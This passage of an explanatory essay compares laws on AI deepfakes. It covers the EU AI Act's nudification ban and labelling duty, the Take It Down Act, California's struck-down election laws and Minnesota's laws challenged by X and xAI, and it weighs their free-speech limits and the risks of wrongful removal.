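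The ban does not cover invented people, cartoons, physically impossible bodies or realistic pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered. Many of the bikini pictures that Grok made of women on X would therefore probably be lawful under this clause. Users break the ban only if they use a system to make forbidden material on purpose. The AI Act's duties for users also apply only to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for purely personal activity. A teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photo would therefore be liable only under criminal law, if at all.

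AlgorithmWatch (2026), a non-profit that studies automated systems, had argued in April for much the same limits. It wanted legislators to exempt consensual nudity and depictions of invented people, and to target tools that lack reasonable safeguards, since no provider can prevent every misuse. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

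### Bills that would protect any likeness

Two proposals would go beyond sexual images. In June 2025, Denmark's government announced a plan to amend copyright law to let people demand the removal of realistic imitations of their face, body or voice. In the United States, members of Congress reintroduced the NO FAKES bill in April 2025. It would give everyone a federal right to authorise digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and would require platforms to remove unauthorised replicas when notified. Neither proposal had become law by the end of 2025.

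Both would make exceptions for satire. These exceptions matter much more than they would in a law about nudes, because many satirists might want a realistic clip of a senator giving a speech, while few need a realistic nude of him. A right over every likeness therefore restricts some of the same political speech as a law on election deepfakes, even though it is meant to protect individuals.

### California's election laws

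California passed two laws restricting election deepfakes in 2024. Christopher Kohls, a satirist who had made a parody campaign advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both. Judge John Mendez struck them down in August 2025, for different reasons.

Assembly Bill 2655 would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported near an election, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). It resembled the Take It Down Act in requiring platforms to remove reported material. Mendez held that the bill conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that generally protects websites from liability for their users' posts, according to one of Kohls's lawyers, quoted in Legal Newsline. He did not have to decide the case on free speech grounds.

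Assembly Bill 2839 let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue its distributors for damages. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge Mendez ruled that the law regulated speech based on its content, viewpoint and speaker. Such a law must normally pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling interest and to use the least restrictive means of protecting it.

California argued that it was restricting knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm and had exempted satire. The judge accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest. But as AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* explains, political speech has the strongest protection under the First Amendment, and the law was not the least restrictive way to protect elections.

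The exemption for satire created another problem because it required a label. Mendez found that the law both censored and compelled speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025). A parodist has to let the audience discover the exaggeration, and a notice at the start gives it away.

California's strongest example was the New Hampshire robocall in Joe Biden's cloned voice. The usual alternative to banning false speech is to rebut it, but a rebuttal may come too late when a fake appears two days before a vote. A law limited to false statements about when or how people can vote would address this danger without restricting Kohls's parody.

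### Minnesota's two laws

Minnesota has both kinds of law. Its 2023 election law makes it a crime to share a deepfake of someone without that person's consent, within a set period before an election, with the intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Its nudification law, which took effect on August 1, 2026 but is now on hold, prohibits companies from letting users make realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person.

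Mary Franson, a Minnesota state legislator, asked a federal court to block the election law. The Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit refused in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed, which weakened her claim of urgency.

X's challenge to Minnesota's deepfake law has not succeeded either. Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reports that the court put X's constitutional claims on hold while an appeal in a related case was pending. The court later rejected X's argument under Section 230. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* explains that X could not show it was likely to break the law, because it is indifferent to why users post deepfakes and does not itself intend to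 influence elections.

Minnesota's nudification ban passed 197 to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). xAI sued five days before the ban took effect. A district judge refused to block it in September, mainly because the company had waited almost three months. He found that the public interest strongly favoured the state but did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

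On October 2 the Eighth Circuit paused Minnesota's ban on AI nudification while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

| Law | Whom it mainly protects | Result | Ground |
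|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 | Voters | Struck down, August 2025 | Section 230 |
| California AB 2839 | Voters | Struck down, August 2025 | Free speech |
| Minnesota's election law | Voters and candidates | Still enforceable after the February 2026 ruling | The challenger waited too long |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | The person in the photo | Paused, October 2026 | None given |

The Eighth Circuit, then, left Minnesota's election law in force but paused its law about intimate images.

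### Is a specific victim enough?

The usual explanation for why intimate-image laws are legally safer is that they have a specific victim, cover a narrow category and depend on whether that person consented. In July a guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) said on similar grounds that Minnesota probably had a stronger case for its nudification ban than California had for its election laws.

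State v. Casillas (2020), decided before the AI laws, is good evidence for this. The Minnesota Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny, the test that California's law failed, and upheld a state ban on sharing private sexual images without consent. But Casillas concerned genuine images, which disclose something private. Because a fake discloses nothing true about the person's body, defenders of laws on fakes have to rely more on arguments about humiliation and damage to reputation.

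Courts can block a deepfake law even when the deepfakes it covers have identifiable victims. Kohls's parody imitated a real woman without her consent, but the California law still failed in court. The Eighth Circuit also paused Minnesota's nudification ban, which requires an identifiable person.

The breadth of the law seems to matter more. The Take It Down Act punishes publication and excludes matters of public concern, whereas Minnesota's ban applies to the tool even if no one publishes the picture. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudification apps but calls the Minnesota law badly drafted and far too broad. MPR News mentions no exception for consent in its description of the ban. If there is none, a company could be penalized for letting a woman alter her own photo.

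A consent rule helps only when the depicted person is the one harmed. Minnesota's election law applies only if the depicted person did not consent, so a candidate can authorise a flattering fake of himself and the law will not protect the voters who believe it. California's law was instead based on whether the audience was deceived. That test fits the harm better, but it is also why the law covered so much political speech.

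Another difference is whether speech can repair the damage. A candidate can tell voters that a recording is fake and publish the real one, but a teenager who convinces her whole school that a nude is fake may still be humiliated. This gives judges a reason to accept the removal of an intimate deepfake while expecting a politician to reply to an election deepfake.

California lost partly on a separate ground, Section 230, a federal statute that Congress can override but a state cannot. A federal version of AB 2655 would avoid that obstacle and face only the free speech argument. None of the rulings in the table involved the Take It Down Act, so its removal duty may be more vulnerable in court than its popularity suggests.

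### Europe's labelling duty

The EU leaves most political deepfakes online but requires disclosure. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Companies that offer AI generators must mark the output in a machine-readable form. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, and similar rules apply to some AI-written text on matters of public interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*. For evident satire and fiction, publishers may make the disclosure in a way that doesn't spoil the work, which reduces the problem that defeated California's label requirement.

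Older generators had until December 2 to comply with the marking rule. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, less than half the maximum for nudification. The Commission published guidelines on July 20, but they are not binding, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* explains that companies can also show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

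The AI Act's labelling duty may not cover invented people, which matters for influence campaigns. The duty applies to deepfakes, which the Act defines as content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and falsely appears authentic. The invented women who praised Donald Trump on TikTok resembled no particular person, so the duty may not cover their videos unless the setting is real, such as an existing stadium. The Act would still require the generator's hidden mark, but an operator can remove it.

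### Wrongful removals and other objections

The strongest objections to the Take It Down Act concern its removal process. A notice requires a signature and a statement of good faith, but the Act sets no penalty for a false notice and no procedure for the person who posted the image to dispute the removal. American copyright law has both a penalty and a dispute procedure.

Platforms have an incentive to remove reported pictures. Suppose a site would face a $50,000 penalty for leaving up a genuine case, and a moderator thinks a notice has only a 2% chance of being genuine. Leaving the picture up has an expected cost of $1,000. Removing it carries no legal penalty, because the Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful. This protection applies only when the unlawful publication is apparent from the facts, and the FTC pursues only failures to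 "reasonably comply". But a moderator with 48 hours and thousands of notices is unlikely to examine each one closely.

The removal part also lacks the conditions that protect the press in the criminal part. If a news photographer posts a picture of a topless protest, a prosecutor would have to show that it was not a matter of public concern. A protester who later regrets taking part could ask a platform to remove the same picture without having to show this. A rival or stalker could also pretend to represent adult performers and report the consensual videos that provide their income.

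How serious this problem is depends on how often people send false notices, which the Act does not require platforms to report. Wrongly deleting a nude usually does less damage than leaving up one posted without consent. Wrongful removals become more damaging if platforms use software that also removes breastfeeding photos or war reporting, or if people learn that calling a picture intimate is the fastest way to get it deleted. Penalizing knowingly false notices, as NO FAKES would for its own process, and letting people dispute removals afterwards would reduce the abuse without delaying help for victims.

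EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepts in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the EU ban addresses real harms. But it argues that legislators rushed the ban through the wrong procedure instead of using the one the AI Act already had for revising its prohibitions. It also objects that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU.

Enforcement will be hard against companies that don't care about European law. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on December 3, one day after the ban began. One day is too short to judge the law, but a fine based on turnover worries a large company with European offices far more than an anonymous operator who can move to another web address.

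### What companies changed

The clearest changes are in how companies handle complaints. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* requires a signature, the location of the image, a statement of good faith and contact details, as the Act does. On its help page from May 2026, the month the Act's removal duty began, xAI promises to remove images within 48 hours.

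The laws are harder to connect with what companies let people generate. xAI's ban on "nudifying" real people appeared in a policy dated August 14, two weeks after Minnesota's law took effect. By then the company also faced investigations in several countries and lawsuits from victims, any of which could have prompted the change. In its appeal against the Minnesota law, xAI told the court that its image tool already had "rigorous protections" against such pictures.

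Election deepfake laws have influenced company rules less than intimate deepfake laws have. California's election laws never bound the platforms for long, and X's description of itself in court suggests that Minnesota's barely applies to a platform that has no view on what its users want to achieve. Speechify built its public watermark checker partly to comply with a California law, but that law concerns a recording's origin, regardless of speaker or subject.
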